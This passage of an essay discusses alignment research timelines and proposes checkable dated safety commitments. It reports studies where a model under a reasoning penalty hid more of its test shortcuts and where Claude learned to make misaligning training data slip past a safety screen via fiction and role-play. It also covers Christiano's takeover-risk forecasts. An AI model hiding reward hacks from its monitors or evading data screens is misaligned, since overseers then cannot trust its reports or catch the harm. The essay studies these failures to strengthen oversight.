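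Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10 percent improvement.

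In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested a different safeguard, companies' screening of training data for harmful content. They told Claude to write data that would pass a screen similar to Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practice against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play.

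The game was deliberately one-sided, and the screen is only one of Anthropic's defenses. An honest developer would not search for harmful data on purpose, but a team with a deadline may keep changing a system until it passes, which can have a similar effect. Suppose an alignment method does not work, and each new version of the system has an independent 10 percent chance of passing anyway. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 65 percent. If the method initially had a 60 percent chance of working, the risk that a passed system is unsafe rises from 6 percent with one version to 30 percent with ten.

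### Why alignment research might move faster

Fusion researchers had to wait years for each new machine, while an AI experiment may take hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores. The agent could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

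For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced people, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding training costs. A human researcher received $150 an hour.

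The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. When agents worked toward a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Anthropic also said that nobody had checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

Even with those limits, no earlier program could try 150 approaches to a problem in two days. AI has also advanced faster in mathematics than many forecasters expected and has now solved some of the field's most famous open problems. Past research programs may therefore be too pessimistic a reference class for alignment work that an AI system can repeat quickly and score automatically.

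The past programs are a better guide to the parts of alignment research that nobody can score. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but not yet whether a model more capable than its overseers is trustworthy. Chen and colleagues chose known faults partly for this reason, and noted that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where people cannot recognize the automated researchers' errors. It is also uncertain how much AI speeds up research as a whole. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its staff believed agents were meaningfully speeding up research. A month later, Google found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from start to finish.

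### How much time researchers think they have

Amodei, who is among the more hopeful, thought in 2025 that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Chen and colleagues think it may soon be practical to automate work on well-understood faults.

Christiano is much more worried. He helped invent the use of human feedback to train language models and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By "takeover" he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them.

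In an interview published by Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk for the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He thought better grading of models' work might help for a few more generations, but he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The remaining hope was that AI systems would find a way to control it themselves.

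Christiano's forecast is hard to check. Someone who thought a yearly takeover risk of 10 percent was as likely as one of 1 percent would still give the 10 percent figure a 48 percent chance after a year without a takeover. Christiano also runs a nonprofit that works on alignment, so he might gain from greater concern about alignment, although his role at OpenAI gives him the opposite incentive.

Hopeful and worried researchers make different forecasts, but both expect AI to do much of the research and think people may need the results within a few years. They disagree mainly on whether developers should keep improving AI in the meantime. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano says companies should stop work on better algorithms now. He wants them to first protect their models and methods from theft, because a company that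 cannot keep its technology secret may be unable to slow down safely later.

Refusing to set dates for alignment will not create more time if powerful AI is coming soon. A date can help a team decide which work to drop and help outsiders see whether the team is falling behind. It can also encourage the team to choose an easier test, or to keep retrying until a system passes. Dates are therefore most useful when missing one delays a system's release, and they are most dangerous if the release will go ahead regardless.

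### What a sound dated promise would contain

A company could turn Amodei's goal of detecting most problems into a promise that outsiders can check.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Result and date | By the end of 2028, find hidden flaws in models as capable as the company's best |
| Outside judge | A named testing group plants the flaws and publishes the result |
| Failure condition | The tools miss any of 59 flaws, flag more than 5 percent of sound models, or are not ready by the date |
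| Consequence | The company releases no more capable model until its tools pass a new test |

The number 59 comes from the same reasoning as the audit of three saboteurs. A tool that misses 5 percent of flaws would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding all 59. The standard is strict, since a tool that misses only 1 percent would fail about 45 percent of the time. A larger test that allowed a few misses would be fairer but would cost more. The judge would also need to plant new flaws for every attempt, or the company could train its tools to find the old ones. Even then, the tools might miss flaws that arise naturally.

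The judge should not depend on the company for its next contract, and it needs access to the model well before release. In 2024 Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises made at a summit in Seoul. The next year it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the model's safety report only weeks later (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, calls this a breach. Whether or not it was, people were already using the model by the time outsiders could read the report.

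Companies have said they will hold back if necessary, but they haven't said what would make it necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes OpenAI's chief scientist as willing to withhold further scaling "as needed". A failure condition would tie that decision to a result that someone else can check.

If the alignment team misses its date, the company should delay the release of new systems, not cut the research budget. A team that would lose its funding would have a reason to ask for an easier test, and the company might close a program that, like NIF, needed only more time. A company may also fear that its rivals will continue while it holds back. It could agree on the same test with them in advance, or state publicly that it will wait only if they do. The second promise is weaker, but customers and governments would at least know that the company might release systems that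 had not passed the test.
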